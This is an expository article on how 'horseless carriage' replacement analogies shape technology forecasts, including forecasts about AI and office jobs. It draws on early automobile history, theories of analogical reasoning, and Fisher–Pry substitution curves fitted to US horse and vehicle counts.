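# Horseless carriages and the replacement analogy: how comparisons with earlier technologies shape expectations about AI

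## Where the phrase "horseless carriage" comes from and what a replacement analogy assumes

A replacement analogy is a prediction made by treating a new technology as a substitute for one older thing and inferring its effects from that thing's role. For example, someone might predict that the car will do what the horse did, that e-mail will do what the post did, or that artificial intelligence (AI) will do what human intelligence does. Some of these predictions are accurate, but in others people expect too little or too much of the new technology. Critics often call this reasoning "horseless carriage" thinking, after the name many English speakers gave the motor car in the 1890s, when its most noticeable feature was that no horse pulled it.

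### The early car and its names

"Horseless carriage" was one of several names for the car in the 1890s. When the newspaper publisher H. H. Kohlsaat announced a motor race in Chicago in July 1895, Americans had not yet settled on a word for the machines, so his *Times-Herald* asked its readers to coin one. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Chicago Times-Herald Race of 1895* (2005), the candidates included "Horseless Carriage," "Vehicle Motor" and "Automobile," and the paper chose "Moto Cycle." Greg O. (2022), in a history of the early trade monthly *The Horseless Age*, reports that people in England said "autocar," "automotor" or "petrocar," while Americans leaned toward "horseless carriage" and "motor wagon." In a January 1899 editorial, excerpted in Automotive History's *First use of the word Automobile in the New York Times*, the *New York Times* called "automobile" nearly indecent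 because it was half Greek and half Latin, but also complained about English speakers' fondness for "the irrelevant word 'horseless.'"

The *Times* had a point, since the word names a missing part and leaves out the engine. But it described the first machines almost literally. Frank Duryea won the Chicago race at an average of seven miles an hour, in a car he had built himself. The first car he and his brother Charles made began as a carriage. In March 1892 Charles, a bicycle maker, bought a worn ladies' phaeton, a light open carriage, from the Smith Carriage Company for $70. Berkebile, in *The 1893 Duryea Automobile in the Museum of History and Technology*, pieced together the rest from the surviving vehicle and the brothers' own accounts. Frank took off the body and springs, cut the spindles from the old axle and welded them to a new one, and later hung a gasoline engine at the back. The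 upholstery and candle lamps were still usable, but the leather dash needed a new cover.

Other parts had nothing to do with horses. The differential, the gear that lets two driving wheels turn at different speeds, was a type made for Columbia tricycles, and the front wheels pivoted much like the fork of a high-wheeled bicycle. The engine layout drew partly on Carl Benz's patents. The Duryeas kept the carriage parts because Charles had little money and needed something to bolt the inventions onto.

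Later makers had a different reason to imitate carriages. Early buyers expected a car to look like one, according to *1908 Stevens-Duryea Model U Limousine*, an exhibit text from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. But a car needed a radiator, a windshield, a horn and a hood, which no carriage had, and makers often trimmed these new parts in brass, which was familiar from carriages. The resemblance lasted longest in cars whose buyers paid for it. Brewster, which had built carriages for a century, brought out its first automobiles in 1915. The Henry Ford's *1915 Brewster Town Landaulet* (2020) describes how the chauffeur dealt with the electric starter and the 55-horsepower engine while the owners rode in a carriage compartment.

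### The Horsey Horseless

On March 13, 1899, Uriah Smith of Battle Creek, Michigan, applied for a design patent on a vehicle body with a life-size horse's head at the front. The Patent Office granted the patent, *Design for a vehicle-body*, on April 11. Smith was a Seventh-day Adventist editor who had lost a leg as a boy and later invented an artificial one with flexible knee and ankle joints, as the White Estate's *Uriah Smith* recounts. His vehicle was called the "Horsey Horseless" and now appears on lists of the worst cars of all time.

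Smith had a practical reason for the horse head, though it looks like a clear case of someone unable to let go of the past. Cars frightened the horses they met, and a frightened horse could bolt with a wagon behind it. Aretha's *Horsey Horseless Carriage* quotes a 1919 magazine article that looked back at a notice of the device and gave Smith's argument that the live horse "would be thinking of another horse," and that by the time it saw through the trick, the car would have passed. Smith also recommended the head as a windbreak and a place to keep gasoline.

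Much of the story is shaky. The argument about the live horse is known only secondhand, through that magazine. ClickOnDetroit's *Rediscovering one of the worst vehicles of all time*, which tracked down the patent dates, found no record that anyone built the vehicle. Most retellings describe the head as wooden, but the hobby blog post Rusty Old Rubbish's *Putting the car before the horse* (2016) points out that Smith never named a material. Smith also wrote satire, so the design may have been a joke, though getting a patent would have been a lot of effort for one.

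Hagerty's *The harebrained idea to help horses get used to horseless carriages* describes an attachment similar to Smith's, patented in 1904 by Henry Hayes of Denver, with an oil lamp inside the horse's head and a rope that closed its mouth and sounded a horn. Lauren Fraser, a horse behavior consultant quoted in the same article, says "a horse would not be fooled" by such devices. Horses got used to cars without this help.

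So Smith probably had a bad solution to a real problem. Cars and horses had to share the road, and a horse's head on a car makes sense only to someone who expects them to keep sharing it for a while. A New York blacksmith of the same period designed a car with its machinery inside an artificial horse and reins for steering. Rhea Purohit, who tells that story in Every's *The Problem With AI That's Too Human* (2025), says the design was meant to comfort human passengers. The two designs would look much alike, and nobody could tell from the shape alone which inventor wanted to reassure customers and which wanted to prevent accidents.

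### From a name to a warning

By the 1960s the phrase was being applied to technologies other than cars. In *Understanding Media*, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan (1964) used it in discussing "teaching machines," early devices for automated instruction. McLuhan thought these machines were really private tutors, and that people had misnamed them on the same principle as "wireless" and "horseless carriage." More generally, McLuhan argued that every innovation passes through a first phase in which people get the new effect by the old method, with some new feature added. In an essay two years later, McLuhan (1966) applied this rule to the computer, saying that people were trying to fit it into the old situation "in the style of" the horseless carriage. A lecture by McLuhan (1966) gave the examples of the first motor cars, which had holders for buggy whips, and new computers, which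 were built as if they were card catalogues.

The best-known version came a year later, in *The Medium Is the Massage*. McLuhan (1967) wrote that people faced with something wholly new hold on to what they have only just left behind: "We look at the present through a rearview mirror."

These are aphorisms, and no count of cases supports their use of words like "every" and "always". McLuhan also kept using analogies. He rejected "teaching machine" as a backward-looking name but replaced it with "private tutor", a comparison with something much older, and he described the computer as an extension of the nervous system. People who give up one analogy usually pick up another, so a warning against looking backward is of limited use without a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones.

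A second saying is used in a similar way in business talk. Henry Ford supposedly remarked that customers, if asked, would have wanted a faster horse. No one has found a source for the remark from Ford's lifetime, so it is not evidence of what car buyers wanted in 1908. Rebecca Bizonet, a former archivist at the museum that holds Ford's papers, wrote in The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford's Quotations* (2013) that nobody has satisfactorily traced the line to Ford and that it begins to appear only in the early 21st century. The idea behind it is older. A post on the Linguist List, *Quote attributed to Henry Ford about customers wanting a faster horse*, cites a 1930 journal article in which Edward Menge observed that breeding faster horses had not produced the steam locomotive. Menge's sentence is about how science advances and does not mention Ford.

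### Why inventors see a supplement first

McLuhan described this habit but said little about its causes. The Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg tried to explain it in a 1996 conference paper, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. He noticed that the people around a new technology tend to think of it as "a mere supplement" to the old one that makes up for a known weakness. In the 1830s and 1840s, people saw railroads as feeders to the canal system, useful where the terrain didn't suit a canal. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy."

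Radio is Rosenberg's fullest example. Guglielmo Marconi thought of it as a telegraph for places that wires could not reach, chiefly ships. He expected steamship companies, navies and newspapers to use it for private messages from one point to another. The British name "wireless" reflects this idea. As late as 1915, J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, expected the wireless telephone to act "mainly as an extension of the wire system." When someone proposed broadcasting to the public, a man who later helped lead the industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because that was the only time one person routinely addressed a crowd. David Sarnoff, an immigrant whose engineering credentials did not match Marconi's, was the one who pictured radio bringing news and music into every household.

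Rosenberg attributes this to people judging new technologies by their crude early state, rather than to stupidity. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw little market for computers in the late 1940s, when a computer meant something like the ENIAC, which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and stood in a room more than 100 feet long. Watson was roughly right about that machine, but he failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

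How useful a new technology becomes also depends on its complements, things that become more valuable when something else gets cheaper or better. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to file for the laser, arguing that light waves had never mattered to communications. They could not have seen their mistake without foreseeing optical fiber good enough to carry telephone calls, which did not exist in the early 1960s. Hardly anyone can imagine a whole new system at once, so people fit the new piece into the system they already have.

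Rosenberg calls this evidence "anecdotal" and says that he deliberately picked cases from among the most important innovations of the century. His selection therefore excludes inventions that people expected to remain modest supplements and that did remain so. The cases show that intelligent insiders can badly underrate a new technology, but they can't be used to estimate how often the modest forecast was correct.

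### Three things people mean by it

People now use "horseless carriage" for at least three different things, and they slide between them without noticing.

Sometimes the phrase refers to copying an old design. Designers use the word "skeuomorph" for a feature that a new object keeps even though it no longer needs it. Purohit's example is the showy front grille on an electric car, which has no hot engine behind it to cool. The entrepreneur Pete Koomen describes similar copying in his essay on AI products that keep the shape of older software. It helps to ask whether a copied feature still serves a purpose, and the Duryeas' $70 phaeton did.

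Sometimes they mean a forecast that the new thing will displace the old. In July 1899 the *Waterford Star*, in an editorial headed *The Horseless Carriage and The Farmer*, asked what the "autocar" would do to farmers who raised horses. It expected the car to spare horses their drudgery in towns and cities, but dismissed the idea that "an entirely horseless age" would ever come. Thomas Edison, whom Purohit quotes, had declared the horse "doomed" as a means of transport. We can judge how far each forecast was right only by later counts of working horses, which did fall steeply, and not by how the car looked.

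People also sometimes use "horseless carriage" to mean describing a new thing in terms of the old one, as "wireless" does. Purohit finds the same tendency in talk about AI, where people measure a system's intelligence by human IQ and give it human roles such as assistant or copywriter.

Each of these can occur without the others. Smith copied a horse and, if anything, expected horses to remain in use. The *Star* made a forecast and copied nothing. The *Times* complained about a description. It is a mistake to treat evidence of one as evidence of another, for instance by citing whip holders on early cars to show that a present-day forecast about jobs is naive. From here on, "replacement analogy" means the forecast. The description often comes first and makes the forecast seem obvious.

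### Five assumptions

A full replacement analogy makes five assumptions. These form a checklist created for this reference to compare cases, and they are not an established theory.

1. Same function: the new thing does the old thing's job and no other job that matters. A smartphone that someone buys to replace an alarm clock fails this on the first day.
2. Same demand: people want as much of the service after the change as before. A household with a new washing machine may start washing shirts after one wearing instead of three.
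3. Same surroundings: the equipment, rules, skills and habits around the old thing stay as they were. A cook who swaps a gas hob for an induction one may find that the copper pans no longer heat.
4. Replacement as a whole unit: the new thing takes over everything the old one did, or nothing. The microwave took over reheating and left the roast to the oven.
5. The old thing as the yardstick: whatever made the old thing good also measures the new one. Someone who judges a phone's camera only by the sharpness of a film camera's pictures will miss why people use it, which is that it is already in their pocket.

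An analogy can satisfy some of these assumptions but not others. Marconi's analogy of a telegraph without wires satisfied the first one for ships, which wanted private point-to-point messages. It failed for households, and the forecast for them was far too small.

Knowing that an assumption is false does not by itself tell a forecaster whether the forecast is too high or too low. In two of Rosenberg's cases, people assumed that the surrounding technology would stay the same, and optical fiber made one forecast too low and the other too high. The Bell lawyers expected much too little of the laser, because the best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once and the first fiber cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000. Satellite enthusiasts expected too much, because that same jump in capacity hurt the prospects for communications satellites, which sank unexpectedly during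 the 1980s.

The older technology can also improve after the new one arrives. Between 1850 and 1880, just after the iron-hulled steamship and the compound steam engine appeared, builders of wooden sailing ships redesigned the hulls and added machinery that cut crews by two-thirds. Anyone comparing the new steamers with the sailing ships of 1850 would have expected steam to displace sail sooner than it did, which was around the start of the 20th century. Rosenberg suspects that competition from steam prompted the improvements, but acknowledges that the timing may have been a coincidence.

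## When an analogy supports a prediction

The five assumptions help to locate where a replacement analogy might go wrong. They leave open why a resemblance between an old thing and a new one should support any prediction in the first place. Philosophers have worried about this since Aristotle, and many of them start from a simple form of argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) it runs roughly as follows:

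1. S resembles T in some known respects.
2. S also has the feature Q.
3. So T plausibly has Q too, or something similar to Q.

S is the source, the familiar case, and T is the target, the case somebody wants to predict. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument can support the conclusion but cannot prove it.

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Both gave light, moved fast along crooked paths, melted metal and killed animals. Pointed metal attracted the electrical fluid, and Franklin asked whether it would also attract lightning. He thought it probable, then added, "Let the experiment be made." The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the same kind of argument in 1785. Other planets orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, so Reid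 thought they might well have inhabitants too. Hardly anyone would deny that Franklin's argument is better, but both fit the three-line form, so the form can't explain the difference.

### Similarities across, causes down

In a 1966 book on models in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested writing an analogy as a table, with the source's features in one column and the target's matching features in the other. The rows show where the two cases are alike or different, and the columns show how the features of each case depend on each other, which Hesse thought was usually through cause and effect. Reid's table has several matching rows, since Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, rotate and have at least one moon. But its columns only list these features and don't show how a moon or rotation helps to produce living things.

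The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) had already named the rows in *A Treatise on Probability*. He called the features that two things share their positive analogy, and the features that only one of them has their negative analogy. Hesse added the neutral analogy, the features of the source that are not yet known to be present or absent in the target. A prediction by analogy is a claim that a feature in the neutral analogy will turn out to be positive. For a farmer looking at a motor car in 1899, the positive analogy included carrying people along a road, and the negative analogy included running on gasoline instead of oats. Whether it could also pull a plow belonged to the neutral analogy.

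In the 19th century, John Stuart Mill thought that counting similarities could give the probability that two things share a further property. If they agree in nine of the ten properties anyone has compared, then by his reasoning the chance that they agree in the next one is 0.9. This doesn't work, because nobody can say what counts as one property. "Has wheels" might be one similarity or four. The person who draws up the list usually wants a particular answer, so the list is not a random sample. And some similarities are irrelevant to the question. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as," among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with," among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do.

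Hesse therefore set two conditions for an analogy to support a prediction. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the predicted feature. The target must also not lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists long treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hotter places to colder ones, and they inferred that the total amount of heat never changes. By the mid-19th century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can be converted into work and work into heat. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable after this discovery.

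Both conditions are a little too strict. Franklin made a good argument without knowing of any cause that tied his twelve properties to the attraction of points. He knew only that they went together in the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article also objects that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. The difference between gasoline and oats matters a great deal to someone who sells oats, but hardly at all to a passenger who wants to know when the car will arrive.

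### Why the wrong comparison comes to mind first

Psychologists have studied how people actually use analogies, rather than how they should. The leading theory is structure mapping, developed by Dedre Gentner. According to this theory, people look for the same system of relations in two cases, whether or not the things in them look alike (Gentner 2025, *Analogy*). "Heat is like water" is an analogy in this sense, while "The tabletop gleamed like water" only compares appearances.

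Gentner distinguishes an attribute, which belongs to one thing (the horse is brown), from a relation, which connects two or more (the engine costs less than the horse). Some relations connect other relations, as when the owner sells the horse *because* the engine costs less. People prefer analogies that share a whole connected system of this kind, with good reason. If the target has most of a causal system but one piece is missing, readers can use the source to infer what that piece might be. An isolated attribute doesn't support further predictions, so knowing that a car and a carriage both have leather seats doesn't help predict the price of oats.

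An analogy can rest on a well-connected system of relations and still mislead, because some of those relations may prevent the predicted outcome. The forecaster has to know whether each relation promotes or prevents it. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably a better candidate for life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, because cold makes life less likely. But present-day Mars is very cold and therefore matches Antarctica in more ways, so a theory that judges analogies by how much they match would favor life on Mars today.

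People recognize good analogies when they see them side by side, but find it much harder to think of one unprompted. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave 30 MIT students a booklet of 32 short stories, 14 of them filler. In one story, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses, she offers him some of her own feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

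About a week later the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any old story each one brought to mind. A third of the new stories were analogies, with the old plot and new characters. In one, a small country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its advanced computers to the attacker, and gets a promise of peace. Another third kept the characters and changed the plot. In one of these, an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers and he then shoots her down with them. The remaining stories shared only individual events with the originals. Finally, the students rated each pair on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well a reader could infer one story from the other.

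Students recalled the original story 78 percent of the time when the new story had similar characters, 44 percent when it was an analogy, and 25 percent when it had only events in common. When the same students rated the comparisons a few minutes later, analogies scored 4.40, similar characters 2.80, and shared events 2.74. Across the story pairs, recall and ratings were almost uncorrelated. Most of the comparisons that came to mind were ones the students considered poor.

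The psychologist Keith Holyoak and an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the rating task's instructions had warned against "superficial" resemblances, which may have pushed the students toward the analogies. Gentner's team dropped the warning in a second experiment, and across the whole series people still judged soundness mainly by shared relations. A more serious objection was that people don't care about invented stories about hawks, so Trench and Minervino tested participants on well-known films they had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Gentner reports that 70 percent used the film in an argument when the new situation resembled it on the surface, and 30 percent when it didn't. In *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, Minervino and Trench (2024) found the same pattern with popular movies and with public events that had gone viral. However, an earlier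 study by Holyoak and Koh, using a medical puzzle, found that surface and structure affected recall about equally. Experts in a subject are also better than beginners at recalling cases by their structure.

None of these experiments was about technology, so applying them to forecasts takes some guesswork. But they suggest why someone looking at an early motor car thought first of a carriage, and why someone reading a chatbot's fluent reply might think first of a human colleague. The first comparison that comes to mind is untested, but it isn't necessarily bad, since in ordinary life things that look alike often work alike.

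### Bartha's test and Norton's objection

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, has proposed one such test, which he calls the articulation model. He also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which criticizes theories that compete with his own. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) reduces the test to two requirements. The person making the argument must state the relation in the source that connects the known features with the outcome, and there must be no compelling reason to think that this relation could not also hold in the target.

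Bartha's favorite illustration comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that the cube may have the largest volume of all boxes whose edges add up to the same length. To test the analogy, Bartha starts from a proof of the result about rectangles, since counting the ways boxes resemble rectangles won't help. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y = c, where c is constant. The area is then x(c − x), which calculus shows is largest at x = c/2, where the two sides are equal.

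The proof depends on three features: a formula for the area, a fixed sum of the sides, and a method for finding a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart to each. If the three edges add up to c, the volume is xy(c − x − y), and calculus can also find the maximum of a function of two variables. So the conjecture is clearly a good one even before anyone does the second calculation. Boxes and rectangles differ in many ways, but none of the differences affects a step of the proof.

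For an argument to pass, at least one of the features that matter must be known to hold in the target, and none must be known to fail there. The rest can remain unknown. Bartha intends this to be a low bar. A hypothesis whose argument passes counts as a serious possibility.

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that looking for tests of this sort is a mistake. In deductive logic, a good rule works every time, so B always follows from "if A then B" and "A." Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no rule for analogies is nearly as reliable. The simple form allows too many bad arguments, so philosophers add conditions, then find exceptions and add more. Even the most elaborate scheme still depends on someone's judgment at the crucial point. The false analogies in handbooks look false only because we now know how things turned out. For example, the comparison of heat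 with a fluid looked strong to a physicist around 1800.

Norton holds that an analogy is justified only by a particular fact about the two cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountaintops catching the sun early, as happens on Earth. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in both places. Given that fact, simple geometry gives the height of the mountains, about four miles for the tallest. The argument depends very little on the Earth, since Galileo could equally have used a person's head turning toward a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

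Another of Norton's examples comes from engineering. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls through friction, and also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy treats the two processes as the same and gives the equation f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate at which heat passes to the wall. Friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer, so the equation is useful if it is true. Engineers tested it by taking measurements, rather than by weighing similarities against differences, and found that it fails for smooth, slow flow and for turbulent liquids, and holds roughly for turbulent gases.

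Bartha accepts that there is no universal logic of analogy, but replies that in many respectable arguments nobody yet knows the fact of analogy, because finding it is the purpose of the inquiry. In the 19th century, some physicists guessed that the bright lines in the spectrum of hydrogen were like the notes of a tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. Although they were wrong, this was a sensible thing to look for. On Norton's account they had no warrant for it, since only the analogy supported the idea that atoms behave like tuning forks. Bartha adds that telling people to find the fact of analogy doesn't help them find it.

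Technology forecasters are usually in the position of Bartha's physicists. If someone had already established a general law about what happens to workers when a machine can do their job, forecasters could apply it directly, without the comparison with horses. Forecasters who need the comparison probably have no such law. Norton's advice becomes useful once they have stated the relation that is supposed to carry over, because they can then strengthen the forecast by checking whether it does.

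### Worth investigating, or probable?

An analogy can easily show that an idea deserves a closer look without showing that it has a fair chance of being true, and people use "plausible" to mean either.

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new compounds for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The curled tail was an excellent reason to run these tests, but doctors needed the results before they could justify prescribing the drug.

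On the standard Bayesian account of probability, a person should raise the probability of a hypothesis only on learning something new. Audiences usually know already that engines replaced horses, so a reminder gives them no reason to think it more likely that AI will replace people. Some philosophers answer that an analogy can still help set the starting probability, before any evidence comes in. Perhaps it can, but nobody has a rule for how high that probability should be. A forecaster who cites the horses and then gives a 70 percent chance that people will be replaced has not derived that figure from the analogy.

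An analogy can support a number when someone has shown that the same relation governs both cases, as with friction and heat in a turbulent gas. Without that, the next best support is a varied set of cases. David Hume observed that people expect one egg to taste like another after eating many of them. Keynes thought Hume should have varied the trials, with eggs from different places and seasons, and might then have learned that a bad egg can look just like a good one. A hundred identical trials provide no more evidence than one, because an extra case is useful only if it differs from the others. By the same reasoning, ten cities in which cars replaced horses are a weaker basis for a forecast about office work than a few cases from different centuries and kinds of work. Methods exist for turning such a collection into a forecast.

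Keynes also noted that a narrow conclusion is safer than a broad one, and that a failed prediction may still have been reasonable, since its merit depends on the evidence available when someone made it. Some old forecasts about technology that look foolish now were reasonable given the evidence at the time, and some famous successes may have been lucky.

### Horses and office workers in a table

Economists have long argued over whether machines will replace human workers as engines replaced horses. Hesse's table helps show what people have to believe to accept the comparison. The source is draft horses and engines, the target is office workers and AI, and the inferred feature is a collapse in employment.

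| | Draft horses and engines | Office workers and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Owners kept horses for the work they did | Employers pay office workers for the work they do |
| Positive analogy | Engines could pull loads that horses had pulled | AI can do some office tasks, such as drafting text and writing code |
| Positive analogy | Owners could compare the cost of a horse and an engine | Employers can compare the cost of a worker and an AI system |
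| Negative analogy | A draft horse did a narrow range of work, chiefly pulling | An office job usually combines many different tasks |
| Negative analogy | A horse could not train for another occupation | A worker can |
| Negative analogy | Horses bought nothing and had no vote | Workers are also customers and voters |
| Neutral analogy | Engines came to do nearly all of the horse's work for less | Not known |
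| Neutral analogy | Growing demand for transport did not keep horses employed | Not known for office work |
| Neutral analogy | No other work paid for the horse's keep | Not known |
| Inferred feature | Employment collapsed | Employment collapses? |

The argument depends on the causal relation shown by reading down the left-hand column, which would also have to hold for AI. Owners kept draft horses as long as the horses' work was worth more than their feed and stabling. Engines came to do nearly all of that work more cheaply. Demand for transport grew, but engines met the added demand, and horses could do no other work that was worth the cost of keeping them. So owners stopped buying and breeding them.

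For office workers, someone would need to show three things. The first is that AI will do nearly everything an employer pays an office worker for, including directing and checking the AI, at a lower total cost. Showing that it can do many of the tasks isn't enough, because a worker may be worth more when a machine does the rest of the job. The second is that if office work becomes cheaper, demand for it won't grow enough to keep everyone busy with the part humans still do. The third is that displaced workers couldn't move into other office work worth their wages. The first point is the assumption of replacement as a whole unit from the earlier checklist, and the second is closely related to the assumption of same demand.

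The table also helps in judging objections. "People aren't horses" is true, but it counts against the forecast only if the speaker can name a difference that breaks one of these links. The ability to retrain might break the last one. The right to vote matters only if voters would use it to change what employers can do, which is possible but needs its own argument. Defenders of the comparison likewise need similarities that bear on these links. Adding that horses and clerks both get tired would extend the positive analogy without supporting the conclusion.

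When owners had no more use for horses, they could stop breeding them, and the number of horses fell. Employers don't decide how many people there are, so a predicted collapse in office employment would have to mean fewer jobs, shorter hours or lower pay. A forecaster who draws the analogy should specify which, since these can change separately.

The left-hand column contains historical claims, which people tend to accept without checking because the outcome is well known. Readers can use counts of working horses to check how quickly engines displaced horses and whether they took over all kinds of work at once.

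## Horses and motor vehicles in the United States: the replacement in numbers

American farms had more horses and mules in 1920, when the country had eight million cars, than in 1900, when it had eight thousand. By 1959 their number had fallen by almost nine-tenths. Most American horses did work that cars never took over, so the usual account, in which cars replaced horses, is right about the outcome but misleading about when and why it happened.

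### The counts

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Horses and mules elsewhere | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million | 3.1 million | 8,000 | none listed |
| 1910 | 24.0 million | 3.5 million | 458,000 | 10,000 |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 2.1 million | 8.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | about 0.3 million | 23.0 million | 3.7 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | no figure | 27.5 million | 4.9 million |
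| 1950 | 7.6 million | no figure | 40.3 million | 8.6 million |
| 1960 | 2.9 million (1959) | no figure | 61.7 million | 11.9 million |

The farm figures come from *Horses and Mules*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) compilation of census totals for the 48 contiguous states. They cover horses, mules and colts, though the rules for counting young animals changed from one census to the next. In 1940, for instance, census takers did not count horses less than three months old, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*.

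The animals listed as "elsewhere" lived in city stables, livery barns and similar places. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives their numbers for 1900, 1910 and 1920, and the rougher estimate for 1930 comes from Nakicenovic's *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (1986). The vehicle counts come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), which uses state records and fills gaps with estimates. The table leaves out farm tractors. It also leaves out buses, which never numbered more than 300,000 in this period.

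The two animal columns add up to 24.6 million in 1900, 27.5 million in 1910 and 27.3 million in 1920. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of animals off farms fell by 40 percent while the number on farms rose by a million, so the national total gave hardly any sign that cars were replacing horses. The number of farm horses began to fall in 1915, but the number of farm mules kept rising until 1925.

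The number of horses and mules changes slowly because the animals can work for many years, but breeding changes faster. In 22 states with comparable records, USDA found that owners registered 16 percent fewer stallions in 1922 than in 1921, a year in which the number of horses and mules on farms fell by less than 1 percent.

The department estimated the number at 3.1 million for 1960 and then stopped collecting the figure, Marketplace (2013) notes. The AI researcher Andy Jones has since used the decline in an argument about human workers.

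### The Fisher–Pry model

Forecasters often describe a replacement with a substitution curve, the S-shaped path that a new technology's market share follows as it rises. J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry published a simple and influential version in 1971:

f/(1 − f) = exp(αt + β)

Here f is the new technology's share of the market, so f/(1 − f) is the ratio of new to old. With one car for every four horses, f is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.25. Time t is in years, the constant α sets the speed of the replacement, and the constant β sets its date.

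The ratio f/(1 − f) grows by the same percentage every year. The share f therefore rises almost exponentially at first, climbs fastest at 50 percent, and then levels off because less remains to replace. The natural logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line over time, ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β, so counts from two dates are enough to find α.

Fisher and Pry assumed that once a substitution is a few percent complete, it will follow this curve to the end. The model leaves out prices, roads and fuel, and it doesn't explain why the new technology replaces the old one. The user also has to decide what counts as the market, and that choice matters a lot.

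The animals off the farm make a convenient example. In 1910 there were 458,377 cars and about 3,453,000 of these horses and mules, a ratio of 0.133, which gives cars a share of 12 percent. In 1920 there were 8,131,522 cars and about 2,084,000 animals, a ratio of 3.90 and a share of 80 percent. So:

α = (ln 3.90 − ln 0.133)/10 = (1.36 + 2.02)/10 ≈ 0.338 per year

Going from 10 to 90 percent raises the ratio from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39/α = 4.39/0.338, or about 13 years. The line crosses 10 percent in 1909, 50 percent in 1916 and 90 percent in 1922.

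A line will go through any two points, so the fit needs to be checked against other years. Extended to 1930, the line gives cars a share of 99.1 percent, compared with 98.7 percent from the counts in the table. This is a fairly easy test, since almost any S-curve would be near 100 percent by then. A harder test is to forecast 1920 from the counts for 1900 and 1910 alone. Those counts give an α of 0.394 and a 1920 share of 87 percent, compared with an actual share of 80 percent. The predicted replacement is a bit too fast, but the forecast is reasonably good for a model that leaves out economic factors.

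Nebojsa Nakicenovic, a researcher at an institute for systems analysis near Vienna, fitted the same kind of curve to a longer run of data. In his fit, cars made up 1 percent of road vehicles shortly after 1900 and 50 percent in 1917, and had fully replaced horse-drawn vehicles by 1930. As a partly independent check, he compared the factory output of cars with that of buggies and carriages. Cars reached half of that output in 1914 and nearly all of it by 1924, about six years before the replacement on the roads was complete.

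Nakicenovic acknowledged that the estimates of animal numbers were inaccurate and unevenly spaced in time. He also counted each animal as one vehicle, although many wagons needed two or more horses and some horses carried riders instead of pulling vehicles. He called the result "by no means conclusive."

### The electric car, which did not run to completion

Electric cars from the same years are a counterexample to the premise that a replacement will finish once it is a few percent complete. Struben (2004) recounts in *Technology transitions* that New York and Boston welcomed electric cars as a clean, silent alternative to horse-drawn carriages, and that one set the world speed record of 61 miles an hour in 1899. Around 1900, most cars ran on steam or electricity. But registrations of electric cars peaked at 30,000 in 1912, when there were already about 30 times as many gasoline cars.

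By then an electric car cost about three times as much as a Ford. Drivers had also discovered they liked touring, and batteries limited how far they could go. Because people used electric cars mainly for short trips in town, nobody had much reason to build charging stations in the country, and the lack of stations kept the cars in town. Gasoline cars had a similar problem with fuel and repairs at first, but their longer range made it easier to manage.

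So a forecaster in 1900 who applied the rule to the car market could easily have picked the wrong winner. A defender of the model could reply that electric cars never reached 1 percent of all road vehicles, horses included, and that Fisher and Pry wrote about two competitors rather than three. Another version covers several competitors and allows a technology to grow, level off and decline. Nakicenovic reports that it had worked in about a hundred cases. However, people usually fit these curves to replacements they already know succeeded. In his own chart of American energy use, Nakicenovic projected that natural gas would take the lead after the 1980s, but oil was still the largest source in 2000.

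### Streetcars, trucks and tractors

The worked example did well partly because it left out seven of every eight animals. It is easy to choose a different market, as Struben does by comparing the 8,000 cars of 1900 with about 18 million horses, roughly the number on farms. If the market includes every horse and mule in the country, the counts for 1910 and 1920 give an α of 0.288 and a forecast that cars would have an 84 percent share in 1930, compared with an actual share of 55 percent.

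Both calculations use the same formula and the same cars. The second fails because it assumes that cars could replace plow horses, when on most farms a different machine had to take over the plowing.

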